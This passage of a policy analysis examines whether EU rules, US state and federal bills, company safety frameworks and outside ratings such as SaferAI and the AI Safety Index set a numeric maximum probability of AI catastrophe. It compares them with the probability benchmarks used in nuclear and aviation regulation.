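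The AI Office could still explain what "acceptable" means, because signatories have agreed to read the whole chapter in line with its guidance. The European Commission has published studies of other parts of the Code, but does not appear to have published a comparable study of the acceptance criteria. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 28, 2026) covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside testers.

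The October study interprets the Code by its wording, context and purpose. Under the same approach, the Code fairly clearly does not require a company to state a maximum probability. The wording allows qualitative estimates. The context includes the AI Act's definition of risk, so a company cannot ignore probability. The purpose is to keep risks acceptable, which could justify a demand for better reasoning about likelihood, but probably not for a numeric limit.

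A harmonised technical standard could set a numeric limit more directly. European standards bodies write these standards, and the AI Act relies heavily on them. Companies may use the Code to show compliance only until a harmonised standard covers their duties. No such standard appears to set a maximum probability of catastrophe for frontier AI models yet.

The leading developers' published criteria don't set a numeric limit either. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all describe acceptable risk in words. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its practices fit the Code. The promises in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework about safety margins and foreseeable conditions closely follow the Code's wording, but neither promise required OpenAI to give a number for its "acceptable levels".

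Signatories give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks but need to publish only summaries, and only "as necessary". A company could therefore have given the Office a numeric limit that it has not published.

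## Do other laws and official guidance set one?

Outside the EU, none of the main laws or official guidelines appears to set a numeric limit either. California and New York define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but describe its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". Guidance in the United States, Britain and China either lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable or sorts risks by features other than probability. In autumn 2026, members of Congress were considering bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. A draft that Anthropic had circulated would allow this only if the danger was imminent.

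Some of these words determine when a developer must stop. Others determine only which risks it has to write about.

| Text | Wording | What the wording determines |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Intolerable | When a company should not develop or deploy a model |
| RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | Unreasonable | When a developer must not deploy a model |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Foreseeable and material | Which risks count as catastrophic |
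| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | Foreseeable and material | Which risks count as catastrophic |
| Anthropic's policy proposal (June 2026) | Significant | When an agency could act against a model |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Foreseeable and imminent | When a court could block a model |

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless they reduced it, would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitment is stricter than anything now in force in California or New York, but it is voluntary. It also leaves the main decision to the companies, because each company's own framework sets out which risks it deems intolerable,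 according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

A company needs a test for deciding whether a risk is "intolerable", and the commitments left the form of that test open. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's policy archive as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment setting, or other factors. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company could therefore have promised to keep the yearly chance of some catastrophe below 1%, provided it could estimate that chance.

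Most companies chose capability thresholds instead. The condition that thresholds be checkable probably encouraged this, since ability is easier to measure than risk.

At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The thresholds would define when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, for example by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. They would not set a shared limit on the probability of catastrophe. The countries do not appear to have agreed on any of these thresholds.

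### Guidance in the United States, Britain and China

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. But it says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends on the context. NIST advises developers to stop safely when risks are unacceptable, such as when catastrophic risks are "present", but it gives no probability above which a risk counts as present. It presumably doesn't mean any risk above zero, since that would stop even a company that rates its catastrophic risk as "low".

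NIST's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covers models that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It, too, lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) similarly advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance and plan what to do when one is reached.

A Chinese national standards committee issued version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. It grades risks by the setting in which people use a system, the system's capability and how widely it is used. Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI have proposed "red lines" for intolerable risks, with "yellow lines" as early warnings. Neither the framework nor the proposal appears to include a maximum probability of catastrophe.

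### "Foreseeable and material"

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. As quoted in a California State Assembly committee's analysis, it defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to harm above the severity anchor. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

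In law, a harm is generally foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated it. This test excludes events that nobody would have thought of, but it doesn't distinguish well between a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance, because a specialist can anticipate both.

"Material" is closer to a probability. American securities law uses the term when it bars companies from misleading investors about material facts. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under that approach, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI causing a million deaths, which is 100 expected deaths a year, might well be material. The same chance of 51 deaths, or about 0.005 expected deaths a year, might not be. A court could decide either case without saying where the threshold lies between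 them. However, California courts don't have to use the securities test, and a developer can't be sure in advance whether a risk is material.

Even if the legislature replaced "material" with a figure, SB 53 would not contain a numeric limit, because it has no general ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous. The adjectives only determine which risks a developer must document. If a risk counted as material from a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, a large developer would have to explain how it manages every risk above that level, but it could still release a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

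California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that both states require developers to explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers therefore set any limit themselves. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California holds companies to their commitments but has no systematic way to check them. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

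New York's law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California has this rule too. Like the AI Office's powers, the rule is easier to apply to numbers than to words. California also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company's own staff estimated a yearly risk of 2%, the company could more easily defend calling the risk "low" on those grounds than publishing a figure of "below 0.1%".

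### The limit that New York removed

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed, in June 2025, came closer to setting a limit. It barred developers from deploying a frontier model that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

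American courts have a well-known way to decide whether a risk is unreasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

The right-hand side of the formula is an expected loss. Hand did not put figures into the formula, and judges and juries usually weigh the same considerations informally.

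The formula doesn't cap the probability. Suppose a model creates a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If safeguards costing $100 million a year would remove the risk, omitting them is unreasonable. If the only way to remove the risk is to withdraw the model, and the model is worth $5 billion a year to its developer and users, the same 1% chance is reasonable. This resembles Anthropic's current test, under which benefits can justify a risk, except that a court would have had the final say.

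According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June text's liability standard was narrower than California's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Lawyers often use that phrase for reasonably foreseeable consequences, so it would be wrong to treat it as a 50% threshold, even though "probable" suggests a chance above 50% in everyday English. A threshold that high would exclude almost any catastrophe that a developer might cause.

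Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that California uses the same definition and that the two states require identical frameworks.

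New York's revision lowered the act's severity threshold from 100 people to just over 50, so the act covers smaller disasters, but it also removed the ban on deployment, the only provision that made a level of risk unlawful. This fits a pattern in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which finds that the strictest state proposals won little support while more moderate ones became law. All the bills CSIS compared define catastrophe by high death tolls or economic losses.

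### Anthropic's framework for legal compliance

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, to comply with SB 53. Anthropic was the first major company to set out such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control.

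The company must follow its compliance framework by law, whereas its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Under the framework, the company also assesses cyberattacks as a category of catastrophic risk, while the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in effect at the time had no capability threshold for them. The company kept that policy as a statement of what it considers good practice, which may go beyond legal requirements or differ from them.

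The two documents are more alike in how they handle likelihood. The compliance framework sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in each category of risk, and it does not appear to set a maximum probability of harm. California law allows a developer to change its framework, including its tiers, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What would let Washington block a model?

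The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which developers signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) says the president's agreement with the industry is "morally binding" and depends largely on companies policing themselves. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These could include a numeric limit, but internal controls normally cover who checks a decision and how, not how much risk is allowed.

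According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and none appears to set a probability of catastrophe at which the government may intervene. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

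The proposals differ in what happens when nobody knows how large the risk is. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so doubt could keep the model off the market. If the government has to justify blocking a release, doubt makes release more likely. Two laws could describe the risk with the same adjective and lead to opposite results for the same model.

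Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligent AI. The ban would not set a limit on likelihood, because it would apply to every such system, however small the chance that it would cause a disaster.

Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June. One option would let a government agency act if a developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with safeguards in place. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. It could also act, without having to show any likelihood of harm, if a developer failed to publish a required report or hired an unqualified evaluator.

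In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, four US Supreme Court justices illustrated the term "significant risk" with two probabilities. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing benzene fumes might be. These examples leave a millionfold range between them. Both also concern the death of one person, and a chance that is tolerable for one death may be far too high for 10,000.

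One safeguard that Anthropic suggests against overreach would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If the company and its evaluator both called a risk "low", the agency might have no grounds to intervene, even though a 1% chance of mass death could reasonably be called both low and significant.

### "Imminent" in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill defines catastrophic risk in California's words, including "foreseeable and material", as quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). The government would have to meet a stricter test to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent,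 exceed the severity anchor, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials would also have to establish that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media.

An independent evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have to make its case to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

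"Imminent" mainly describes how soon a harm may come. Suppose one model's help gives a group a 50% chance of releasing a deadly pathogen, but the group needs another 18 months. A second model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack this week. The first danger is 50 times as likely to end in catastrophe, but only the second is imminent in the ordinary sense. A judge might read the term more broadly, for instance because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, but Commerce could not count on that.

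The judge's confidence is separate from the likelihood of a catastrophe. In most American civil cases, a party must show that its claim is probably true. If that standard applied, Commerce would have to convince the judge that the model probably poses an imminent risk, not that a catastrophe will probably happen. A judge could be 90% sure that a model creates a 2% chance of catastrophe within days and still have to decide whether 2% is enough.

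Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In terms of Hand's formula, the draft spells out the burden B but does not require the court to weigh it against P × L.

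Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model needs a meaningful standard to prevent abuse, but not one so high that the government never uses the power. He compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects the comparison because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He adds that even under workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Under such a rule, a fairly small probability could justify a short interruption, since a mistaken order would do much less harm than a permanent ban.

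Critics also attacked what both sides called the "risk thresholds", meaning the 50 people and the $1 billion. TechSpot joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently wouldn't be a problem. Cimino answered that Anthropic had taken the figures from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Lowering them would bring smaller disasters within the bill but would not give a judge a figure for how likely a disaster has to be.

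Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts of the draft that override state laws. According to Hashim, the leaked draft would also bar Commerce from ever setting standards for what counts as a safe model. Congress would therefore have to pass another law to add a maximum probability of catastrophe, even if estimates became reliable enough to support one.

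## How do outside raters score developers on risk tolerance?

Outside raters give developers very low marks for risk tolerance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies for the nonprofit SaferAI, and none reached 25% for setting a tolerance. The companies lost more than half of the missing points because they gave no numbers, but nine of the twelve would still have scored below 25% if the scoring had ignored numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also finds that thresholds are "rarely quantitative". However, the institute counts test scores and death tolls as quantitative too, so a company could correct that fault without saying how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be.

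### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI rated the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments and had then published a framework. Its researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and two colleagues checked the 780 scores for consistency. They published the quotations and reasoning behind every score so that readers who disagree can find the exact passage. SaferAI had first released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported at the time that even companies known for promoting safety, such as Anthropic, fell far short.

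Overall scores in the study range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts. One part, risk analysis and evaluation, gives 35% of its weight to setting a risk tolerance, which therefore makes up 8.75% of the overall score. SaferAI divides that share as follows:

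- about 27% for describing the tolerance for each risk, at least in words
- about 27% for attaching a probability to each harm, even if only words describe the harm
- about 27% for giving both the probability and the severity in figures
- 20% for the process, split between consulting the public or regulators and justifying any tolerance that is laxer than in other industries

The two numeric criteria match the two forms of risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues allow in SaferAI's own risk management framework. The table omits the criterion for giving both probability and severity in figures because all twelve companies scored 0% on it. G42 is a technology company in Abu Dhabi, Naver is a South Korean internet company, and Magic is an American start-up that builds coding models.

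| Company | Tolerance in words | Tolerance with a probability | Process | Risk tolerance overall | All 65 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% | 33% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 34% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
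| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 5% | 4% | 20% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |

Small differences between these scores mean little. The scale has no steps between 25%, 50% and 75%, so if SaferAI had rated OpenAI's description one step higher, OpenAI would have tied with Meta. For risk analysis and evaluation as a whole, OpenAI leads Meta by 28% to 27% in the study's main text, but Meta leads by 30% to 25% in the appendix.

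### Missing numbers or vague words?

Every company scored below 25%, which was almost inevitable given the missing probabilities. A company that described its tolerance perfectly in words, but gave no numbers and had no process for choosing that tolerance, would score only about 27%.

On average, the companies scored about 8 out of 100 for risk tolerance. By SaferAI's weights, they lost about 53 points for missing numbers, 19 for weak descriptions and 20 for the process.

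Companies could still have scored higher with better wording. If SaferAI had dropped both numeric criteria and kept the relative weights of the others, Meta would have scored about 43%, OpenAI and xAI about 29% each, and the other nine companies between 6% and 14%. Google DeepMind scored poorly on wording because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. It also expressly declined to set risk acceptance criteria for misalignment.

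SaferAI's scores for risk tolerances stated in words are, if anything, generous. Meta scored 75% for listing "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. This list is closer to a severity anchor than to a risk tolerance. In its checklist, SaferAI defines a tolerance as the maximum risk a company will accept, but lets the company express it as a scenario. On a stricter reading, Meta would have lost most of its lead.

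The few points that companies earned for probabilities are even odder, because no company stated a probability. OpenAI and Magic got 10% for putting figures on severe harm, and Meta got 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits". But xAI got nothing for its severity anchor of 100 deaths or $1 billion, which SaferAI credited under the criterion for words instead. A consistent rule would have given all twelve companies zero for probabilities.

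The missing numbers explain little of the companies' low overall scores. The two numeric criteria are together worth less than 5 points out of 100, so a company could score 95% without stating a probability. The median company lost 82 points, most of them for other reasons, such as having no process for discovering new kinds of risk or no risk committee.

SaferAI gives separate scores for other numbers, namely "key risk indicators" (measurable stand-ins for risk, such as test scores) and numeric standards that safeguards must meet, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numeric risk indicators, and none scored above 10% for numeric standards for safeguards against misuse. SaferAI also scores whether a company has shown that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the risk below its tolerance. No company scored above 50% on that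 criterion, and nine scored 10% or less. This gap is more serious than a missing number, because a company that stated a limit of 1% a year would still have to connect it to its tests and safeguards.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published its index four times since 2024. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Thirty-five of the indicators also appeared in the winter 2025 edition.

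A panel of seven experts reads evidence that the institute has collected and gives each company a letter grade for each area. Panellists grade the areas closest to their expertise and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades for each area, then averages the area grades. Unlike with SaferAI, nobody can work out how much a missing probability lowers a company's grade, because risk tolerance has neither its own score nor a fixed weight.

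On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework of their own but received a D−, partly because they had signed general commitments and have safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also lack frameworks, failed.

The Future of Life Institute says developers still have too few quantitative thresholds, as in earlier editions of its assessment, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. It advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

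The evidence given to the panel shows how broadly the institute uses "quantitative". It applies the word to xAI's former test cutoffs, to the scores on hacking challenges that help Meta classify a model's cyber risk, and to the deaths and dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. None of these is a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Meta could make its thresholds more measurable by setting similar cutoffs for biology tests, where it discloses none, without addressing likelihood. The advice to Anthropic goes further, because a "risk-tied" threshold must be connected to the risk in some way, but it doesn't specify a probability either.

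The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both assessed xAI's August 2025 document. The institute found "quantitative thresholds" in it for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. SaferAI gave it 0% on both numeric criteria for risk tolerance and 10% for numeric risk indicators. These judgments are compatible because xAI's figures measured how its models behaved in tests, not how likely a catastrophe was. The institute's panel still considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked them to decisions about releasing a model.

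Other ratings differ for similar reasons. SaferAI, which looks only at frameworks, scored Google DeepMind and Meta almost equally. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers research and model reports, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Did the 2026 rewrites change the scores?

The SaferAI study predates the rewrites. It assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

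Under SaferAI's weights, a company can abandon its main promise about acceptable risk and lose little of its overall score, so the rewrite may have little effect on Anthropic's rating. Anthropic had received 50% for its commitment to pause if its safeguards proved inadequate, a criterion worth 3.25% of the total. If it lost all credit for that commitment and for its risk tolerance, its overall score would fall by about 2 points, from 34% to 32%.

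SaferAI lowered some scores when companies revised their frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind had previously illustrated its threshold for automated AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 of its framework removed the doubling and the dates, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates". SaferAI marked the company down, including on how it describes its risk tolerance in words, because its thresholds had become less precise and because it now lets comparisons with competitors help justify a release. The doubling measured the speed of progress, so removing it did not affect the numeric criteria for risk tolerance, on which the company already scored zero.

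The summer 2026 index covers most of the rewrites, including version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's and a new framework that Meta published in April. But it used xAI's August 2025 framework, which xAI had replaced in December, and for OpenAI it listed only the older Preparedness Framework.

Between the two editions, Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's at C. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F. These grades cover a wide range of topics, including military contracts and whistleblowing, so they are weak evidence about the frameworks.

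The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. One panellist thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework because the panel found it the most detailed and credited its outside reviews. A company can therefore get a high grade for explaining itself well even if it has loosened its limit on risk.

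### Are numbers the right test?

In its criteria, SaferAI assumes that a good framework contains a numeric risk tolerance, but it is not a neutral judge of whether that is true. Three of the study's six authors (Murray, Campos and Papadatos) also co-wrote the framework from which they derived the criteria. They disclose this and describe the criteria as an aspirational benchmark drawn from industries with decades of experience, such as aviation and nuclear power.

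Outside raters give two reasons for wanting companies to state an explicit risk tolerance. Without one, a company reveals how much risk it accepts only through its choice of safeguards, which makes the decision hard for outsiders to examine. A stated tolerance also makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards, especially if the tolerance is a number, because numbers are harder to reinterpret than words.

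But the study gives a company marks for having a number, however high that number is. A company that announced it would accept a 20% yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people, and applied that limit to every risk, could earn full marks on both numeric criteria. It would lose at most 10% of the risk tolerance marks for failing to justify such a lax limit. A company that carefully explained in words why it considered its risks tiny would get about half as many marks for risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments exist, not how good they are.

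A low score is good evidence that a published framework leaves something out, but it doesn't show that the company's models are dangerous or that the company has no numeric limit. SaferAI did not count system cards or risk reports, so Anthropic got no credit for describing an uplift of 2.8× or less as acceptable. A limit that a company uses internally or has given only to a regulator would not count either.

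*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford-led paper by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards for risk management, but gives no scores. One standard, ISO/IEC 23894, advises organisations that use AI to consider how they will define and measure likelihood and determine the level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a company link its thresholds to severity and likelihood, and explain why it chose words or numbers. A company could do both without stating any probabilities, for example by defining "unlikely" and using it consistently.

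The five frameworks also fall short of this more lenient test. Ziosi and colleagues find that most thresholds are qualitative and only implicitly connected to risk. Companies often don't explain how a test result translates into a likelihood of harm, or whether the same tier represents the same level of risk in different areas. For example, a company's top tier could carry a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe for cyberattacks but 0.01% for biological weapons, a hundredfold difference under the same label. The frameworks do contain useful practices that general standards lack, such as quick preliminary tests that trigger a deeper assessment.

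The three assessments are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, although its own panel did the grading. Three of the Oxford-led comparison's 23 authors work at SaferAI. This overlap matters little for the factual finding, since anyone can read a framework and check whether it states a probability. But the assessments' agreement that companies should tie their thresholds more closely to risk comes partly from the same few people.

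The scores also don't show why the numbers are missing. Stelling and colleagues note that the best practices in corporate governance would together earn 75%, against a median of 20%, while those in risk analysis and evaluation would earn only 28%, against a median of 17%. They suggest that companies have neglected governance methods that already exist, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That is plausible, but the scores for numeric tolerances would be the same if every company could estimate its risk and preferred not to commit itself. SaferAI contributed to the writing of G42's framework, which has no numeric risk tolerance either, and this is slight evidence against the idea that companies only need better advice.

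## How have numeric limits worked in other industries?

SaferAI drew its benchmark partly from aviation and nuclear power, and critics of AI developers often point to the same two industries. Regulators there publish figures for how likely a disaster may be, but they treat them as guidance rather than binding limits. American reactors and airliners must satisfy binding rules written mostly in words, and officials use the figures to help judge a design or to judge whether the rules are strict enough. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also treats its figures as guidance.

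| Field | Figure | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Severe damage to a reactor's core | A benchmark, not a condition of a licence |
| Aviation (US) | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, or less | Each kind of system failure that would cause multiple deaths | Guidance on meeting a binding rule written in words |
| Workplaces and industrial sites (Britain) | At most 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public | The death of an individual | Guidance; the law requires whatever is "reasonably practicable" |

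### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. For years it judged them safe enough without stating how much risk remained. Within two months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee urged it to consider numeric goals, according to the agency's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The commissioners tried out a set of goals for two years and adopted the final version in 1986.

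The policy's general goal is that a nuclear plant should bring people "no significant additional risk to life and health", and it also sets two numeric goals. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. A method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 for new types of reactor converts these percentages into yearly chances of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

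The risk to people near a nuclear plant depends on the weather and the speed of evacuation, as well as on the reactor. The probability of core damage is easier to calculate, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it as a stand-in. In 1990 the commissioners called a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". At that limit, 100 reactors would average about one core damage accident a century. A companion guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year covers large releases of radiation before people nearby can evacuate. A plant at the core damage benchmark would meet this guideline if no more than one in ten of its core damage accidents led to such a release.

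Plant owners estimate these frequencies in a probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up the expected frequency of each sequence of failures that could damage the core. The NRC endorses a standard from two engineering societies for these assessments. But in 1990 the commissioners decided that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and an NRC staff paper from 2000 notes that the safety goal policy "was not a regulation". An owner gets a licence by complying with the ordinary regulations, and a plant can keep running with a calculated frequency above the benchmark.

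The benchmark still affects what the NRC asks of owners. If a plant is above it, an owner who uses risk calculations to request a licence change should propose only changes that do not raise the frequency. When the NRC considers requiring a safety upgrade, a cut in that frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as a substantial improvement, although the upgrade's benefits must also justify its cost.

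Another of the NRC's numbers failed because nobody could define the event it applied to. In 1986 the commissioners proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but they did not specify how large. After several years of work on a definition, their staff concluded in 1993 that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. The commissioners let them stop working on it.

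The goals also leave out some serious risks. They cover deaths but not contaminated land, which was a major consequence of the Chernobyl accident. The 1983 trial version excluded sabotage because there was "no basis for measuring risk", and the NRC goals still did not address security matters in 2000, according to the staff paper from that year.

### Aviation

*System Safety Assessments* (2024), the binding rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. The FAA defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. One in a billion per flight hour appears only in the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and manufacturers may propose another way to comply.

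British officials derived the figure in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of these accidents came from the aircraft's systems, so they set a target of one per 10 million hours for all such failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the target equally:

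1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The limit on each failure keeps the total risk on target only if an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures. An aircraft with 500, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the intended risk.

To show compliance, a manufacturer identifies what could go wrong, rates the severity of each failure and analyses its probability. The FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, the manufacturer can't rule it out by calculating a probability below one in a billion. The manufacturer must also assume that any single part may fail, however reliable it is. The FAA acknowledges that data on parts are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates, and it allows a result up to three times the nominal figure.

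The FAA's binding rule does contain one relevant number, though it limits the probability of a contributing failure rather than of the catastrophe itself. Some catastrophes require two failures, one of which may go unnoticed for several flights. The rule caps the combined probability of these hidden failures at 1 in 1,000.

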